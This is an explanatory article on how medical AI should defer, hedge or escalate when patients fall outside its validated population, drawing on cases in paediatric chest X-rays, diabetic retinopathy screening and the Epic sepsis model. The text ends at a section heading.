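# How medical AI should defer, hedge and escalate when it is confident about patients it was not validated on

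## Why a confident model can be wrong about unfamiliar patients

Many medical AI systems that read scans, estimate risks or answer patients' questions attach a probability or score to each answer, called the model's confidence. Developers measure how often a model is right on particular patients, machines and clinics, which together make up its validated population. Hospitals also treat people outside that population. A model can be highly confident and still wrong about these off-distribution patients, who differ from the data used to develop it.

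A four-month-old girl at a hospital in Yongin, South Korea, had a normal chest X-ray. A commercial program, developed on adult X-rays and intended for patients aged 19 and over, marked her thymus as a nodule and a consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or pus). The thymus is a gland behind the breastbone that is large in infants and shrinks with age. The program gave the finding a score of 88%, and it displays any finding that scores above 15%. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes her case in a study of 2,273 children's X-rays. The program also found nothing, or the wrong thing, on about a third of the 347 X-rays where the radiologist found disease.

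Her case is not rare. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers used software trained on adults to assess children, without adapting it. Performance fell in all but two studies and was worst for children aged two and under.

The program could have abstained, deferred, hedged or escalated when it processed her X-ray. Abstaining means withholding the answer, so the screen shows no score, and whether anyone else looks at the image depends on the hospital. Deferring means leaving the decision to a clinician, here the paediatric radiologist who read the image as normal. Hedging means showing the finding with how uncertain it is and what would change it, for instance that the shadow may be a normal thymus, that the program was validated only on adults, and that a radiologist's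 reading would settle the matter. Escalating means sending her to a more senior clinician or to more urgent care, for example by moving her to the front of the queue in an emergency department. Escalating because of the 88% score could have led to tests or antibiotics for a healthy baby. If the program had missed pneumonia in a sick child, there would have been no score to prompt escalation, and deferral would have helped that child.

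### When answering is cheaper than deferring

The usual trigger for deferral is a threshold on confidence. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, give the standard formal version, selective prediction. It has two parts. A predictor f turns a patient's data x into an answer f(x). A selection function g(x) equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 when it abstains, and in practice g(x) is 1 whenever confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

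- coverage = E[g(X)], the share of cases on which the model gives an answer;
- selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)], the average loss on the accepted cases, where Y is the truth. If every error counts as 1, this is simply the error rate among accepted cases.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate, provided that the more confident answers really are the more reliable ones.

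A rule that Chow published in 1970 sets the threshold for answering according to how bad errors and deferrals are. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and d for a deferral. If the most probable answer is right with probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The model should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ d, which means p must be at least 1 − d. A hospital that regards twenty deferrals as about as bad as one error has d = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.95.

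Medical errors are rarely all equally harmful, so a model should defer when the expected loss of its best available answer exceeds the loss assigned to a deferral. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed disease 20 and a deferral 0.5. A patient with a 4% chance of disease should then go to a clinician, because the answer "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, even though it is 96% likely to be right. Some hospitals may not want to assign a loss to deferral. They can instead fix a tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, the share of cases the model answers, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning a loss to deferral, which is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss and stop at a cut-off.

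The rule assumes that p is the true probability for the patient in question. To choose correctly, it only needs an estimate that falls on the same side of the threshold as the true value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it says that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of these probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But for an off-distribution patient, the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model reports 0.97 and the true probability is 0.70, then with d = 0.05 the rule accepts the prediction at an expected loss of 0.30, when deferring would have meant a loss of 0.05. The rule cannot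 detect this mistake because the reported probability is its only information about the patient.

### Calibration and the population behind it

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. This is an average over a group of patients. Suppose a model gives answers with 95% confidence for 90 adults and 10 infants. If it is right for 98% of the adults and 68% of the infants, it is right for 95 of the 100 patients and counts as calibrated, even though 95% is far too high for the infants. If the mix of patients changes, the average changes too. Calibration can also hold for one diagnosis and fail for another, which matters for the intensive-care models discussed later.

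A model's calibration can also change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate of 2.8%. Yet it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUROC that stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the decade and showed no systematic decline. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, and 0.5 is guessing.

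Models commonly rank patients well but are poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every predicted risk leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change which patients fall above a deferral threshold. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports that, among 11,338 COVID-19 patients in nine low- and middle-income countries, four models ranked patients well on average but were all severely miscalibrated. A good AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a confidence threshold will work there. Direct evidence for medical images is thin. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that most researchers still test calibration within a single dataset, which leaves open whether it holds in another.

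### How a new population can differ

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of change, which require different remedies. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) defines the two classic ones.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A new scanner, older patients or a ward of infants can cause it. The girl's X-ray is an example, because a radiologist would call it normal in any hospital, but the program's developers had not trained it on infant chests. The remedy is to collect data from the new group and rely on a clinician until that data is available.

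In label shift, the disease becomes more or less frequent, while sick patients and healthy patients each look as they did before. Bayes' rule then shows how much a model's probabilities should change. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Suppose a model calibrated at Mount Sinai gives an image a 90% probability of pneumonia. Those odds are 9 to 1, against starting odds of about 0.52 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by about 17. At the NIH, the starting odds are about 0.012 to 1, and the same image raises them to 0.21 to 1, a probability of 17%. Anyone who knows the new frequency can make this correction. The formula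 doesn't fully describe the difference between these two hospitals, because the Mount Sinai labels also counted X-rays on which a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

The hardest case is a condition that was absent from the training data. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses on their list, so a patient with any other condition still receives one of them. Even a program that scores each finding separately can report only the findings on its list. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested a later version of the program from Yongin on children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg. One four-year-old had a malformation of the veins and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The program marked the right spot but labelled it as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation. This was useful as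 an alarm, but the diagnosis was wrong, and no recalibration would have corrected it because the right answer was not among the possible outputs.

### Cues that work only at the training hospital

A model can learn something that is true at its own hospital but useless elsewhere. Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. Ranking those images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing an image's origin can't help, the pooled network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

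A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. It was helped by the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but most other regions of the image were each enough on their own to do this.

Zech and colleagues isolated the cause in a further experiment, using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on images from a third system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall there alongside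 such a large gain at the training hospitals.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar result for a network that detects hip fractures. Its AUROC was 0.78 on ordinary test images and 0.67 once researchers matched patients with and without fractures on factors such as age, sex and pain. When they also matched on scanner model and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, which is close to guessing.

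Such cues produce false confidence because the model still responds to them at other hospitals. If traces of a portable scanner raised the pneumonia score at the training hospital, they also raise it at hospitals where portable scanner use is unrelated to who is ill. The usual test on held-out patients from the training hospital cannot reveal this, since the cue also predicts pneumonia in those patients.

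### Confidence far from the training data

False confidence also comes from the mathematics of the networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that this happens in networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

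1. Because every unit is either off or linear, the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Inside each region its raw class scores, the logits, are linear functions of the input plus a constant: f(x) = Vx + a.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are finite in number and convex, so beyond some point αx stays in one region for good.
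3. In that region the gap between the top class k and any other class j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), where v_k and v_j are rows of V. The gap grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the confidence in the top class equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes). As the gaps grow, the sum goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1.

With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The result holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two rows of V are identical. Hein and colleagues checked it by scaling up images of random noise until ordinary networks reported 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. A confidence threshold doesn't protect against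 this, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides all logits by a constant, doesn't either, because the gaps still grow without limit. Changing the network's design can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes all the others far from the data.

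The theorem does not explain the case of the girl in Yongin. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, ordinary networks still reported over 95% confidence on nearly all of it, but that test used noise rather than images of patients. An infant's X-ray has pixel values in the same range as an adult's but shows different anatomy, which the theorem does not address.

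The theorem applies more naturally to hospital records, where a unit error can multiply a laboratory value by a thousand. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested this in *Trust Issues* (2020) on models that predict death in intensive care. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and most of the models became more certain as the multiplier increased. They also excluded groups of patients from training, by sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis, and then tested the models on those groups. Newborns were the only group for which the models' uncertainty stood out. The other groups' records contained ordinary values in unfamiliar combinations, which is a more typical clinical problem than values far outside the training data.

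There is evidence that a model's confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency across eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the single answer that would do best if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals inside the network, so the constants it adds to those signals dominated the output. The tendency has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know when one can rely on it.

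In screening, this drift toward the training average would be poor protection. Only 1.2% of the NIH training images show pneumonia, so a network whose output drifts to that average predicts "no pneumonia" with 98.8% confidence, which is above a 95% threshold.

### A thousand patients

A small group of unfamiliar patients can account for most of a model's confident errors. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients belong to the population the model was validated on and 100 do not. The model answers when its confidence is at least 0.95 and defers otherwise. It answers for 720 of the 900 and gets 3% of those wrong (about 22 errors). It also answers for 80 of the 100 and gets 30% of those wrong (24 errors). The unfamiliar patients are therefore 10% of the cases it answers but more than half of its errors.

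A validation study on the first group would have reported an error rate of 3%, but the hospital's error rate is 5.7%. Monitoring how often the model defers would not reveal the problem, because it answers 80% of cases in both groups.

One response is to raise the threshold, say to 0.97. Suppose the model then accepts 480 validated patients with an error rate of 2.5% and 50 outsiders with an error rate of 28%. The outsiders' error rate hardly changes, because the model's confidence about them is only weakly related to whether its answer is right. Another response is to keep the threshold at 0.95 and add a scope check, a separate test of whether the patient belongs to the validated population. Suppose the check catches 80% of outsiders and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that neither rate depends on the model's confidence. The last column counts each deferral as 0.05 of an error, as in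 Chow's rule above.

| Rule | Accepted, validated | Accepted, outside | Errors | Error rate | Deferred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 720 | 80 | 45.6 | 5.7% | 200 | 55.6 |
| Threshold 0.97 | 480 | 50 | 26.0 | 4.9% | 470 | 49.5 |
| Threshold 0.95 and scope check | 684 | 16 | 25.3 | 3.6% | 300 | 40.3 |

The two remedies leave about the same number of errors, but the higher threshold sends 170 more patients to clinicians, and the model worked well for most of them. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which catches patients near the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, which catches patients far from the training data. A confidence threshold does the first and a scope check does the second, so a threshold lets through a patient who is far from both the boundary and the training data.

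The advantage depends on the quality of the check. If it flagged the same number of patients at random, the error rate would be 5.7%, and if it missed exactly those outsiders whom the model gets wrong, the rate would be 5.2%. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn of the second possibility, since a check that is itself a learned model may fail on the same patients as the model it checks. A later section covers how well such detectors work on eye and skin images, as well as learned deferral, which takes into account the clinician's errors and the model's.

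The program could have sent the Yongin girl's X-ray to a radiologist based on her date of birth alone. Shin and colleagues found that the program was right on 89.5% of all the X-rays, and on 96.9% once they excluded children aged two and under. These figures leave out enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by different standards in small children. The exclusion sent a third of the X-rays back to radiologists. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the age limit after seeing where the errors fell. Changing the cut-off for displaying findings would have helped the girl less. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a cut-off of 44.5 suits children aged 2 to 14 better than the adult setting of 15, but her score of 88 is far above both.

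A rule that excludes patients by age or sex is easy to inspect, but it covers only the differences that someone thought to write down, and it denies the excluded patients any benefit from the model. Goetz and colleagues discuss a breast cancer model trained only on women, and nobody should trust its predictions for men. They accept withholding it from men for now, provided the men see an expert clinician and receive care of an equivalent standard.

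## Eye screening that refuses photographs it cannot read

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Several AI systems can now read retinal photographs in ordinary clinics, and they usually check first whether a photograph is good enough to read. This scope check is narrow because it doesn't assess the patient. When a photograph fails, the software abstains, and the clinic has to decide what to do for the patient.

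### Google's model in eleven Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retinal specialists. Half of these doctors practise in Bangkok. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, most people with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work.

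For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google model to screen for retinopathy. Before the model arrived, a nurse photographed the retina, made a first assessment and sent the picture to an ophthalmologist, who was usually off site. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but could not grade its severity. They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The model could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

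Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a set quality. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020 that the model rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs in the study. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and some tried to retake or edit it. Editing is worrying because it may get a photograph past the check without adding any information about the retina. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the software ran on remote servers. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two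 hours, with people waiting since 6 a.m.

Under the old system, the photograph was sent to the specialist, but after the model rejected a photograph, the patient had to travel instead. The model's abstention was therefore a deferral that mostly burdened the patient.

### What IDx-DR accepts

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to report on retinopathy without a clinician reading the photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The FDA's summary of the decision, available through Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the software to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Review of Optometry's *Artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy* lists patients whom clinics should not screen with it, including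 pregnant women, anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites in the United States. The company that makes it funded the trial. Ordinary clinic staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after four hours of training, as follows:

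1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision).
2. The software checks that they show the right area of the retina, and tests focus, colour balance and exposure. If they fail, it indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
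3. If all three attempts fail, the operator gives eye drops that widen the pupils and has up to three more attempts.
4. The software then reports "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality. The first category includes swelling at the centre of the retina, called macular oedema.

An independent reading centre graded better photographs of the same patients, taken by certified photographers. Of the 852 people with a completed grading, 819 (96.1%) received a result from the software and 33 received "insufficient quality". Among the 819, the software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also adjusts specificity for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients. Another 40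 people had no completed reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Ten of the 33 people without a result (30%) had more than mild disease. Abràmoff and colleagues group these 33 with the 40 and describe all 73 as people they could not fully analyse. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black patients made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The paper reports only the lens difference as significant, but comparing the counts for Black patients directly gives a p-value of about 0.001. A refusal rate of 4% can therefore affect some groups more than others.

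Under the FDA's label, clinics should immediately retest a patient who has no result or refer them to an eye-care provider, because someone whose retina remains unreadable after drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. This instruction turns the software's abstention into a deferral, as long as the patient can reach an eye-care provider.

### Sharp photographs of the wrong patient or disease

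A quality check measures properties of the picture, so it can catch blur, darkness, false colours and a badly aimed camera. It passes a sharp photograph even if the patient is pregnant or had laser treatment years ago, unless the laser scars happen to disturb the measurements. Only staff who ask about pregnancy and past laser treatment can keep these patients out, so a clinic needs an exclusion list as well as a quality check. Utah's prescription renewals, discussed later, also rely on exclusion lists.

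The same gap exists for diseases, because the software looks only for diabetic eye disease. Its label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma. In the trial, 11 of the 819 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software returned "not detected" for six of them. It did the same for 13 of 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. These answers were not errors, but a patient could easily take "not detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy.

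Quality checks can also miss unreadable photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different AI system at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The software rejected four eyes, none with a cataract. A low refusal rate may therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the check accepts nearly all of them, and only a comparison with human graders can show which.

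### Counting the patients without a result

Reported accuracy depends heavily on how researchers treat refusals. The largest contrast comes from *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,716 patients screened with IDx-DR at Karlsburg, a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. Staff did not use eye drops. They could not photograph 98 patients and had incomplete sets of photographs for another 35. The software rejected the photographs of a further 438 (25.5%), so 571 patients, a third of the cohort, had no result.

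The table applies three ways of counting to both studies. The German patient counts follow from the percentages that Poschkamp and colleagues published.

| Patients without a result | US trial: sensitivity | US trial: specificity | Germany: sensitivity | Germany: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% | 165/183 = 90.2% | 798/962 = 83.0% |
| Counted as wrong | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% | 165/313 = 52.7% | 798/1,403 = 56.9% |
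| Counted as referred | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% | 295/313 = 94.2% | 798/1,403 = 56.9% |

With refusals left out, the software looks slightly more sensitive in Germany than in the US trial. Yet it detected only about half of the German patients who had more than mild disease, because 130 of the 313 patients in the study never received a result. More than mild disease was also more common among those 130 (23%) than among the patients who did receive a result (16%). The third row is the fairest description of a screening programme in which every refused patient sees a specialist. This happened in Karlsburg because the study gave every patient an examination with dilated pupils within a week.

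Eye drops probably explain much of the difference in refusal rates. In the US trial, 23.6% of participants needed them before the software could give a result, so a US clinic without drops would also have got no result for roughly a quarter of its patients. The German cohort also included patients outside the US label, some as young as six.

Many studies report only the first row. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports a sensitivity of 99.3% for IDx-DR in detecting referable retinopathy, but this excludes 107 of 865 patients for poor image quality, 84 of them because IDx-DR had rejected their photographs. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, shows how much the choice of denominator can change a result. It found that 73.3% of all photographs were readable. The share rises to 94.2% when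 the count excludes people with eye conditions that prevented a good photograph and the 159 remaining participants who had no readable eye.

### Later results for Google's system

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every photograph as a safeguard, and specificity was about 95% for both. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines retinopathy, macular oedema, unreadable photographs and poor vision. The study excluded people if staff could not photograph either eye, so the results leave out the patients who were hardest to photograph. According to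 a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, it is not yet known whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral.

The system, now called ARDA, has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. ARDA judged 20.9% of them unreadable for retinopathy, close to the share it rejected in Thailand, even though the Indian protocol allowed up to three photographs per eye and then eye drops. Age was the main risk factor for an unreadable photograph. ARDA could not read 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients.

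Ophthalmologists judged only 13.1% of the same photographs unreadable. ARDA therefore refused at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read, more than a third of its refusals. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose its own threshold.

The programme refers every patient whose photograph ARDA cannot read. Brant and colleagues report that every patient known to have severe or proliferative retinopathy (the most advanced stages) received a referral, but they did not measure how many of these patients attended their referral. The effect of a refusal varied by site. At the tertiary hospitals an ophthalmologist examined everyone anyway, and at the vision centres a technician examined the eyes and an ophthalmologist reviewed the case remotely. The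 diabetes clinics offered only the photograph and ARDA's reading, so a patient whose photograph it could not read left without any assessment of their eyes.

### When the nearest specialist is far away

The case for strict refusal is that a false "not detected" may be worse than no answer. A wrongly reassured patient may not be screened again for a year or more, and about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Patients with unreadable photographs have at least as much retinopathy as others, and the cataracts that often spoil the pictures may also need treatment, so referring these patients is good medicine if they can get to the appointment.

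The argument against refusing these photographs concerns patients who can't easily get to a follow-up examination. Even in the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Under Chow's rule, described in the previous section, a model should answer more often when deferral is worse for the patient. A uniform quality threshold ignores this, because it refuses the same photographs whether the follow-up examination is down the corridor or 100 km away.

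Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which flags poor photographs and suggests referral but still gives them a severity score. Its maker, the Dutch company Thirona, provided the analyses free of charge. At its standard setting, RetCAD would have led to 369 referrals, compared with 900 for IDx-DR, but it would have missed 13 patients with severe disease instead of two. At a lower referral threshold, it would have missed two and led to 766 referrals.

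How the two systems compare depends on how many patients without a result go on to see a specialist. If they all do, and so does everyone the software flags, the German figures imply that specialists find about 94% of patients with more than mild disease using IDx-DR and 95% using the adjusted RetCAD. If only half of the patients without a result go, the figures are 73% and 87%, and if none go, they are 53% and 80%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because Poschkamp and colleagues chose RetCAD's lower threshold on the same patients they tested it on. Still, strict refusal seems hard to justify where few refused patients will ever reach a specialist, unless the clinic has another way to get an answer.

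One such way is to hedge. Poschkamp and colleagues suggest reporting a severity score along with how much the photograph's quality reduces the score's reliability, so that a clinician could weigh a doubtful result against the difficulty of the journey. Another is to send the refused photograph to a remote ophthalmologist, as Thai nurses did before the model arrived. The Indian figures suggest this would settle more than a third of refusals. It would have helped less in Karlsburg, where an ophthalmologist could read the photographs of 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR. The main obstacle there was the quality of the photographs, so dilating drops or a better camera would have helped more than a second reader. Cheaper equipment may make the problem worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in the share of readable photographs when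 field workers use handheld cameras without drops.

Clinics can also arrange referrals in advance. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by employees of the company behind LumineticsCore, describes four US health systems that adopted it. Three had no eye specialists of their own and made agreements with outside providers before they started using it. Staff booked follow-up appointments for patients with signs of disease before those patients left. The paper does not report how many patients received no result, or whether those patients also left with an appointment.

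## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 changed the patients

Eye-screening software accepts or refuses one photograph at a time, but sometimes most of a hospital's patients change at once. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 patients filled the wards, hospitals cancelled routine operations, and a widely used model for predicting sepsis began sending far more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off for every patient.

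Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives.

### A score for every patient

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside that software. Its first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs are demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff receive an alert when it reaches a threshold.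 *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

The model computes a weighted sum, so it produces a score for any patient, including one with a disease that did not exist when Epic chose the weights. It has no output to indicate that a patient is outside its population. A low score can mean that the patient is well or that the weights don't suit the patient's illness.

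Epic's sepsis model already performed poorly before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these and missed 44, and it also flagged 159 without sepsis. Only about 5 of the 22 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

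Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, the same 5 per 1,000. But the threshold was within Epic's own range, and raising it to reduce false alarms would have meant missing more than 44 patients.

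Part of the problem was how Epic defined sepsis when training the model. It identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned partly from doctors' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment for sepsis.

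### Three weeks in spring 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan, before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. It used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, by days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
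|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Between the first row and the row for day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Cancelled operations partly explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts, because they removed patients who rarely did. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share only to 14%. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, and they produced about 410 more alerts a day.

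Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus, so the right answer for the same inputs had changed.

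This explanation is plausible, but nobody had shown that the alerts were wrong. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they say only that such a shift could have caused the increase. Some of the flagged patients were very ill. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that 28.2% of hospitalisations with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals involved sepsis caused by the virus. In the first months of the pandemic, a third of those patients died. An alert could correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

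### Deferring for a whole hospital

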